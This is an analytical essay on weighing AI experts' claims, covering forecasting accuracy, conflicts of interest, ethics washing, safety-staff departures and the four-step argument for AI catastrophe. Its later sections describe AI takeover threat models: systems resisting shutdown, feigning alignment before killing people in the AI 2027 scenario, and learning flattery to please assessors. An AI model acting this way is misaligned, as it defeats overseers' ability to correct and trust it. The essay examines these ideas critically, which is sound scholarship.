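| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. The four rows of the table aren't independent tests, because one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, explains most of the results. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives roughly 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence for the experts.

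Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. Experts in both fields expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, but they were more accurate only on AI. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will advance, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

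None of this shows whose view of the long-term danger to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the best short-term forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the worst. A good record on three-year questions is a reason to trust someone's next three-year forecast, but so far it is little help in judging their longer-term forecasts.

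### Four commentators, claim by claim

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Emily Bender all appear regularly in debates about AI risk, usually under the same label, "AI expert". Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The ratings below use Collins and Evans's terms. They are rough, and someone who knows these people's work well might change a few ratings.

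| Subject of the claim | Hinton | LeCun | Yudkowsky | Bender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How neural networks learn | Contributory | Contributory | Interactional | Interactional |
| How language carries meaning | Interactional | Interactional | Layperson | Contributory |
| Why an AI might resist control | Interactional | Interactional | Contributory | Layperson |
| When AI will surpass people, and what follows | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
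| How much risk is acceptable | Layperson | Layperson | Layperson | Layperson |

Few people alive have better credentials than Hinton and LeCun on how neural networks learn. Hinton helped to establish backpropagation, the method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, and LeCun developed networks that could read handwritten digits. But work done decades ago doesn't show that they know what a new model can do, and a junior engineer who spent last week testing that model may know more about it.

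Bender has the strongest claim to expertise when the subject is language. She has spent her career studying how linguistic form relates to meaning, so a computer scientist who says that a chatbot "understands" is making a claim in her field. Her own claims about what understanding is, however, belong to philosophy. LeCun has made a clearly wrong prediction on this subject. In early 2022 he said that a system trained only on text would never learn some basic facts about the physical world, and he chose as his example that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year, though his broader doubts about language models may still be right.

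**Why an AI might resist control.** Yudkowsky has the weakest credentials of the four, since he has no degree, but he has contributed the most to this problem. He worked on it long before most computer scientists took it seriously, and he co-wrote an early technical paper on designing systems that let people correct them. Hinton turned to the subject publicly only in 2023, and many excellent AI researchers have never learned its basic concepts. But the field Yudkowsky helped to found was small for years, and its members read one another closely, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. Bender hasn't worked on the problem, and her view that language models understand nothing doesn't settle it.

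None of the four has a forecasting record that a layperson could rely on. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would do the job better. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, a better forecast than either group in the tournament made. But in the late 1990s he expected world-changing nanotechnology by about 2010. Bender mostly criticises other people's predictions and has made few dated ones of her own, so there is little to check.

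**How much risk is acceptable.** All four fail Frank and Klincewicz's criterion, and Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics doesn't help him meet it. If he says that a 10% chance of extinction is far too high, he may well be right, and the audience can weigh his reasons like anyone else's. His knowledge of neural networks is relevant to whether the chance is 10%, but not to whether 10% is too high.

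## Checking who pays the experts and what their advice can change

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he did so to be able to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. Leaving didn't change his expertise in neural networks, but it gave listeners a reason to think he was telling them everything he believed.

### How interests enter

An employer can dismiss people and decide what they may see and publish. Shares, or the promise of shares, can bind people even after they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

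Grants influence experts less directly, because funders mostly choose questions and leave the answers to the researcher. Frank and Klincewicz describe how funding calls, conferences and job openings reward academics for presenting their existing work as AI ethics. More than 20% of philosophy job advertisements now mention AI, according to an analysis reported in Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026). The blog's author, Brian Leiter, expects many weak hires, because few philosophers know the area. So a professor who has never taken a company's money still gains if the public believes that AI raises serious new moral problems.

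People who write and speak for a living depend on an audience, which may want alarm or reassurance. Some interests have little to do with money. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, admits that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

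The odds used earlier to weigh agreement between experts can also show how much an expert's financial interest should matter. In that example, one good expert's endorsement raised even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose instead that the expert works for the company selling a new model, and calls 95% of safe models safe but also 60% of unsafe ones. If this expert calls the model safe, even odds rise only to 95 to 60, which is about 1.6 to 1, or 61%.

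If the seller's expert says "unsafe", the odds that the model is unsafe are 8 to 1, or 89%, because the expert says this about 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. The same warning from a disinterested expert would raise the probability to only 80%. Testimony from someone with an interest is therefore weaker evidence when it suits them and stronger evidence when it doesn't. In practice, the hard part is working out which answer suits the speaker.

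Listeners don't need to discount an argument because of who paid for it if they can check it themselves. The formula that shows why two measures of fairness conflict would be just as correct if a statistician on Northpointe's payroll had derived it. But most arguments about AI include some claims that listeners have to take on trust. A company researcher who argues that a model is safe because it passed an internal test asks the audience to trust that the test was hard and that nobody left out a worse result. The audience should ask for the results, and who pays the researcher matters most when the company won't release them.

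### Shopping, washing and other abuses

Organisations have interests too, and they can use experts to advance those interests. Ethics washing means displaying ethical activity to avoid regulation or real change. In 2019 Luciano Floridi named five abuses of this sort, and Frank and Klincewicz find the same pattern in all of them. One expert says a practice is acceptable, another says it isn't, and somebody with a special interest decides whose advice takes effect. This works because outsiders can't tell which of the two is really an expert.

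Ethics shopping means picking principles or advisers to fit what an organisation already planned to do. Frank and Klincewicz give the example of the British government, which disbanded its data ethics advisory board in 2023. Anonymous members told a reporter that the government had not welcomed the board's work. The department responsible said it preferred a "more flexible approach" of picking advisers from a pool. Frank and Klincewicz concede that nobody can be sure of the motive without the details, and the change may have been innocent, since no small board covers the whole of AI ethics. But a standing board can give advice that nobody asked for, while advisers in a pool answer the questions put to them. If a minister dislikes the answer, the department can call someone else next time.

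Bluewashing means taking superficial steps, or making misleading claims, to look ethical. Frank and Klincewicz imagine a company whose ethics committee promotes transparency but never stops anything. Critics suspected Google of something similar when it announced an advisory council of eight outsiders in March 2019. Floridi had agreed to serve on it. Employees petitioned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google scrapped the council little more than a week after announcing it. The council never met, so nobody can say whether its advice would have changed a product, but Google had chosen every member and could dissolve the council at any time.

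Floridi defines ethics lobbying as using talk of ethics to delay, weaken or replace a law. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made an accusation of this kind in April 2019 about the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which he sat. He counted only four ethicists among its 52 members. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, but other members had the phrase taken out. Metzinger concluded that industry was cultivating ethical debate to buy time, though he also thought the group's guidelines were the best available anywhere. His charge looks weaker today because a binding law followed. The EU AI Act bans social scoring, though it doesn't cover military AI.

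Ethics dumping means moving work to places with weaker rules. Time magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. This comes close to ethics dumping, though the purpose of the labeling was to make a chatbot less abusive. Floridi uses the term "ethics shirking" for doing less ethical work where the return seems lower. Frank and Klincewicz define it slightly differently, as shifting to activities that need no ethical oversight. Shirking is hard to document because it looks like an ordinary change of plan from outside. Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 while it was rushing to release AI products, but it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

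Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 doesn't fit any of Floridi's five terms. She co-led an AI ethics team there and had written a paper with Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for complying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her. The paper still came out three months later and became one of the best-known in the field.

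Cases like these have made many people cynical about anything called ethics. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls this reaction "ethics bashing", which treats moral philosophy as nothing more than ethics boards and corporate self-regulation. She replies that moral philosophy is a way of inquiring that people can use to judge a company as well as to improve its image. Calling a company's ethics board a sham is also a moral judgement, and anyone who makes it needs moral reasons to defend it. Bietti's reply defends moral philosophy as a discipline, but it doesn't defend a philosopher who sits on a sham board.

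### Philosophers on the payroll

Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, recounts that DeepMind was already hiring philosophers in 2017, when a friend told Gabriel to apply there. Such hires became news in 2026. In April, DeepMind advertised a job with the title "Philosopher", according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said of philosophers that his company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

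| Philosopher | Company | Work there | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic | Leads the team behind the "constitution" for its model, Claude | None listed |
| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic | Claude's character and constitution | None; came from a grant-making organisation |
| Ben Levinstein | Anthropic | Not stated | Leaving a tenured post at Illinois |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic | Alignment and Claude's character | On leave from Texas; teaches in New York |
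| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | Leads a team on ethics and alignment | Formerly at Oxford |
| Henry Shevlin | Google DeepMind | Machine minds; relationships between people and AI | Associate director of a Cambridge centre |

Floridi has called the departures from universities a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) rejects that as obvious nonsense, because philosophers with doctorates still far outnumber academic jobs, and asks for actual figures. The nearest thing to figures is the list in Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), which names ten philosophers at Anthropic and DeepMind. Readers added others at Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere. Tenured professors leave less often. When Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) asked whether Levinstein was the first to go to an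 AI company, a reader pointed to an earlier move to Meta.

The best case for these jobs is that philosophers can now change how a widely used system behaves. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher quoted in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), points out that Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in training. The company can check whether a principle changed the model's behaviour and retrain the model if not. The constitution mostly gives reasons, because a bare rule can backfire. If developers tell a model to always give distressed users a fixed list of support services, it will do so even when the list doesn't help. It may also learn from the rule that it is the kind of assistant that follows procedures instead of paying attention to people. Keohane concedes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much the constitution changes the model's behaviour, or how reliably.

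In a smaller example, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*.

Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic and his terms of employment just before he started. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company, Anthropic included, build superintelligence yet. He joined because he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, and thinks good work inside a company can be worthwhile even if the company is harmful overall. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but may write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also worries about absorbing his colleagues' views and about owning shares, so he plans to manage his finances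 so that he can afford to leave.

By the arithmetic above, Carlsmith's statement that his new employer, Anthropic, might help cause human extinction deserves extra weight because it was inconvenient for him, while his judgement that the company does more good than harm deserves less. The approval rule covers the one subject he now knows far more about than his readers do.

Critics doubt that a good contract is enough. Floridi has suggested that philosophers hold two posts at once, keeping their university chair and their right to publish and dissent. Shevlin has roughly this arrangement, according to his CV (Shevlin, 2026). Akyol (2026), in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, answers that the daily work can change philosophers whoever employs them. He coins the word "hinker" for somebody who helps to implement a framework without asking whether it is justified. Companies need audits, checklists and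 risk registers, so they tend to reward people who are good at those, and a philosopher may stop asking who chose the requirements. Akyol offers this as a warning and gives no example of a philosopher who has changed in this way. Carlsmith's essay is some evidence against him, but Carlsmith wrote it before he started the job.

Aziz Huq, a constitutional lawyer, objects to the word "constitution" because it suggests public accountability, when no court enforces the document and the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. Keohane agrees. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute is still in the courts. So a company can stick to a written value even when doing so hurts it, but as Keohane says, nothing outside Anthropic obliges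 it to do the same next year.

A similar commitment at Google did not last. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Google has since agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, according to Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Baird's profile. DeepMind's ethicists seem to have more influence over how a chatbot talks than over whom Google sells it to.

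### Dismissals and resignations in autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the evaluator METR to independently investigate the same incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

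OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not said publicly what they did. The researchers give a different account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he says that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about how well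 OpenAI could monitor its latest model.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more confidential material, and the three have their reputations to protect. The dismissals didn't suppress METR's report, which had already come out in late August. But a company that invites an outside investigator can also fire the employee who talks to that investigator, without giving the public a reason. In their joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access. Auditors depend on a company for access even when they take no money from it.

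Other researchers left by choice. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives (AFP, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Benton left Anthropic for METR, arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Resigning means giving up income and colleagues, so these people very probably mean what they say. But their resignations don't show how many of their former colleagues agree, since the most worried researchers are the most likely to leave.

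On 8 October Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Carlsmith shares much of Bengio's fear but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks insiders can improve how a company tests its models, shares evidence of danger and supports regulation. He also admits that working there may make people trust the company more than they should. They would probably disagree less if someone could show how often an insider's objection has stopped a release, but the companies hold most of that evidence.

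Bengio has an interest here too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that he says will put safety ahead of commercial pressures (Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*). Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and it recruits from the same small pool of researchers. He may be right that they should leave. But he once believed what his work required him to believe, and he would presumably accept that this could happen again.

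### The same standard for every side

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, many listeners treat it as an admission against the company's interest, since the warning invites regulation. Others call it advertising, because a product that might be so dangerous sounds powerful enough to be worth buying, and strict licences could shut out smaller rivals. Both effects are real, so the 8 to 1 from the example is too generous. What the speaker asks for is a better guide, because a chief executive who supports a rule that would delay their own next model is giving something up.

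Founders who dismiss the danger need the same check. Yann LeCun left Meta and started a company that builds alternatives to language models, so his view that language models are a dead end now helps him sell his company. In his favour, he held that view for years while Meta was paying him and spending heavily on language models.

Safety groups often depend on donors who already share their worry. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that is now called Coefficient Giving (Forethought, *Consciousness and competition*). His team was supposed to examine whether the organisation's beliefs about AI were correct, and it tried to write for readers who didn't trust its staff, which is good practice. But a donor who thinks AI is dangerous will tend to fund researchers who agree, so the published research can lean one way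 without anyone being bribed.

Critics also have positions to protect. Bender co-wrote *The AI Con*, and Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Either would lose readers and invitations by announcing a change of mind. A founder can have much more at stake, in shares worth billions, so the same standard can justify discounting a founder's views more than a critic's. But pointing out who pays an expert can't settle the debate in any side's favor.

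An organiser can put four questions to every speaker, and to anyone who cites an ethics board as a safeguard:

1. Who pays you? Ask about shares, grants, and book and speaking income as well as salary, and have each speaker tell the audience in a sentence.
2. Who can dismiss you? For a board, ask who can dissolve it. For an auditor, ask who can cut off access.
3. May you publish? Find out what needs approval and whether the speaker has signed a promise not to criticise anyone. An article that disagrees with the speaker's own funder is better evidence than a clause in a contract.
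4. Has your advice ever stopped anything? Ask for a particular product, deal or release that somebody delayed, changed or dropped because of it. The advice may have been excellent even if the answer is no, but then nobody should count the adviser as a safeguard.

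## Commentators who fear or expect catastrophe

Two speakers can pass these checks and still contradict each other about whether AI will kill everyone. Journalists often place such people on a single scale. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), for example, contrasts Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. It is more useful to compare commentators' views on how capable AI will soon become, whether people can keep it under control, and which harms matter most.

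| Position | How capable will AI soon be? | Can people control it? | Which harms matter most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Far beyond people, quite possibly within a decade | Not with anything like today's methods | Extinction |
| Catastrophe is a substantial risk (Hinton, Bengio, Christiano, Amodei) | Far beyond people, perhaps within a few years | Perhaps, but nobody knows how yet | Loss of control, and misuse by people |
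| Language models are a dead end (LeCun) | Limited, until somebody invents a different kind of AI | Yes, through good design | A few companies controlling the technology |
| AI is a normal technology | Powerful, but slow to spread | Yes, by familiar means | Accidents, misuse and inequality |
| Alarm is the bigger danger (Huang) | Very capable | Yes | Benefits lost through delay |
| Present harms come first (Gebru, Bender, Crawford) | Less capable than companies claim | The companies need controlling first | Discrimination, surveillance, exploited workers |

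Some of these people don't fit on a line from "doomer" to "booster". Amodei would be near the doomers, yet his company builds some of the world's most powerful models. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, rejects the choice between apocalypse and redemption because accepting it means ignoring data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Placing her in the middle would suggest that she is mildly worried, when she is angry about something else. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert doesn't fit either. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes the risk of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. LeCun and Huang would be placed together because both dismiss the alarm, although LeCun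 expects little from language models and Huang sells chips to the companies that train them.

### The argument in four steps

Most people who fear catastrophe rely on some version of the same argument.

1. **AI systems will become far more capable than people.** This step goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Nothing suggests that progress has to stop at the human level.
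2. **Training doesn't reliably give these systems the goals people intend.** Stuart Russell made this the centre of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Engineers usually give a machine an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and the machine will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that greater intelligence won't correct the mistake.
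3. **Many different goals would make a very capable system dangerous.** In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing machine, if it were capable enough, would try to avoid being switched off, protect its goals from changes and acquire more resources. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead.
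4. **Competition will lead somebody to deploy such a system anyway.** In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which a team can go faster by skimping on safety. In their model the danger can grow when more teams join, and also when the teams know more about each other's progress.

If all four steps hold, people will lose control to a system that has no reason to keep them alive. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in 2025, describes one way this could end. In the scenario, an AI system waits until its makers believe they have aligned it, then cures most diseases and ends poverty. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes this ending with open disbelief. Each added detail makes a story less likely,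 but someone can reject the details and still accept the four steps.

Few people outside a small community had heard this argument before 2023. In March of that year, the open letter mentioned earlier asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on. In May, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had not signed the letter, but they signed the statement, which didn't ask their companies to do anything in particular. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

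### Yudkowsky and Soares: almost certain

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). The New York Times article *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a reporter there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

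The book's claim is conditional, so it is compatible with a lower estimate of the chance that catastrophe will actually happen. In October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity doesn't have another decade at more than 50%, but he also said that governments could still prevent this. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares stopped saving for retirement about ten years ago, which is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that he is right.

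Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than other commentators that training will produce the wrong goals. They give two main reasons. First, engineers don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, since natural selection "trained" people to have children, and people invented contraception. Second, very few of the goals that training could produce would allow humans to survive if something much smarter than people pursued them.

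Their other reason is that there may be no second attempt. Aircraft engineers can learn from crashes, but the first AI system able to defeat its makers could also stop them from correcting it. Methods that have worked only on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a stronger one. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a critical review of the book, begins with this episode.

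The overall probability depends heavily on the training step. Suppose someone gives each of the other three steps a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. If they also think training is 99% likely to fail, the overall probability is 85%. If they think it is 40% likely to fail, the overall probability is 34%. To reach an overall probability of 99.5%, the four steps would have to average about 99.9%.

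Soares would object to this calculation because he thinks many routes lead to the same end. He compares humanity to an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Soares is sure Carlsen would win, though he doesn't know which piece would deliver checkmate. The comparison works for what happens after a fight begins. But we trust Carlsen to win because he has a long record of beating people, and no superintelligence has such a record. The comparison also assumes that the AI is an opponent, which the training step has to establish.

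The book's tone is partly deliberate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully hedged messages and might act on a clear one. Readers can't easily tell how much of the book's certainty comes from its argument and how much from this strategy.

### Hinton, Bengio, Christiano and the insiders: too likely to accept

Other commentators accept much of the argument but think people might still avoid the worst. The table gives some of their estimates, with Soares's for comparison. The estimates for Hinton and Amodei come from Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

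| Who | What might happen | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takes over | Within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takes over, if development continues at full speed | Within three years | About 50% |
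| Nate Soares | Humanity comes to an end | Within ten years | Above 50% |

These people are estimating different things. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die. The table therefore doesn't show that he considers extinction five times as likely as Hubinger does.

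Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, once led alignment research at OpenAI, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He opened that November's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also quotes him telling the audience that an AI accident would most likely kill most of them. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

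Christiano went into more detail a few days later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He saw roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a risk of takeover "significantly more" than 10% if developers race ahead. If only a superintelligent system could take over, these figures imply that it would have well over a 30% chance of doing so within the year. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, which is a bleak view of training but far from 99%.

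The most widely read warning of the autumn came from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views on X. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate given the pressure the companies are under, but not fake. Coxon also said that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

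Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He gave his personal estimate as more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* includes his view, which many reports left out, that the risk from current models is low. He worries instead about AI that improves itself, which he says is happening faster than expected.

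Bengio puts less weight on extinction. In a September interview published by RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said an AI attack that shut down a banking system would already be very serious. He wants treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could still agree with much of his position.

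The disagreement about training affects what people think should happen next. Those who see it as a hard but solvable research problem think more time and better methods could make AI safe, and that a job at an AI company can be worthwhile. Those who think it is hopeless with anything like today's methods see stopping as the only remedy. Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would buy the entire supply chain for AI chips and refuse to sell any. He could also imagine supporting air strikes on a foreign data centre that had a real chance of producing superintelligence.

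### Will AI research speed itself up?

Most insiders now base the first step on recursive self-improvement, and Lambert doubts that version of it. He expects "lossy self-improvement" instead. AI systems are superhuman at mathematics and some programming, but he thinks they still have massive limitations in intuition, creativity and other kinds of reasoning. People also have to decide how to divide a company's computers and staff. As AI speeds up the work it is good at, the rest takes up a growing share of the time.

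For example, if AI did 80% of a research project a hundred times faster and the other 20% took as long as before, the project would take 20.8% of the original time. Research would go less than five times as fast, however quickly AI did its share.

In reply, Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that these helped to change his view. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can often check the answer, so Lambert could accept all of these results and keep his theory. But the slow 20% may shrink as systems improve. If it fell to 5%, the same project would go almost 17 times as fast.

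Lambert's objection is a stronger reason to expect the first step later than to reject it. AI could become far more capable than people through decades of ordinary progress, without an intelligence explosion. That would give researchers more time to solve the other problems. The extra time would matter a great deal for Christiano's three-year estimate, but much less for the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

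### Does training fail?

Critics of the second step can point out that training mostly works. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say their more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time. The comparison with evolution also has a weakness, because engineers, unlike natural selection, have a goal and can test a model, look inside it and train it again.

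The usual reply is that good behaviour in a test may have the wrong cause. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio gives flattery as an everyday example. Developers reward answers that people approve of, hoping to get true and helpful ones, but people often prefer to hear what they already believe, so the models learn to tell them that. A more capable model could learn to please its assessors in ways they would never notice. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

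Many researchers hope that AI systems will work out how to align their successors. This sounds circular, because people would have to trust a system before they had solved the problem of trusting it. It is less circular if the helper is weak enough to control and people can check its work, as they can check a proof they couldn't have found. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* sketches how researchers might solve the technical problem (Carlsmith, 2025).

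The flattery example shows that training can reward the wrong thing, which is a reason for serious doubt about training. But developers noticed the fault and can work on it, so the example alone doesn't support near-certainty of catastrophe. That depends on the further claim that researchers will fail to notice or fix the faults that matter most.

### Can anyone predict behaviour from goals?

Most of philosophers' doubts concern the third step, but a small model shows why many people find it convincing. Suppose a machine has ten possible futures, one that it reaches by letting people switch it off and nine that it can reach only by staying on. If its goal is random, so that each future is equally likely to be the one that best satisfies it, there is a nine in ten chance that the machine has a reason to stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind.

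The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the same idea with decision theory in 2024. He found that agents with random desires lean towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping their options open. He found no such leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give only weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. In the example of the ten futures, a machine that would rather stay on may not be willing to hurt anyone to do so. Developers also don't choose goals at random.

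Defenders reply that training can produce a worse outcome than a random draw would. Developers reward systems for finishing difficult tasks, which a system can't do if someone switches it off. Bengio adds that models first learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and gain control over their lives.

In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine needs general intelligence to outdo people at everything, and that includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. But they argued that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for intelligence in a narrower sense, meaning skill at achieving a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider a silly goal rather than destroy the world in pursuing it.

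An intelligent machine might question its goals, but thinking about a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up. A clever swindler can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Müller and Cannon identify a real gap in the argument by showing that the step from great intelligence to fixed goals needs separate support. But assuming that an intelligent machine will come to share our values would be just as rash as assuming that its goals will stay fixed.

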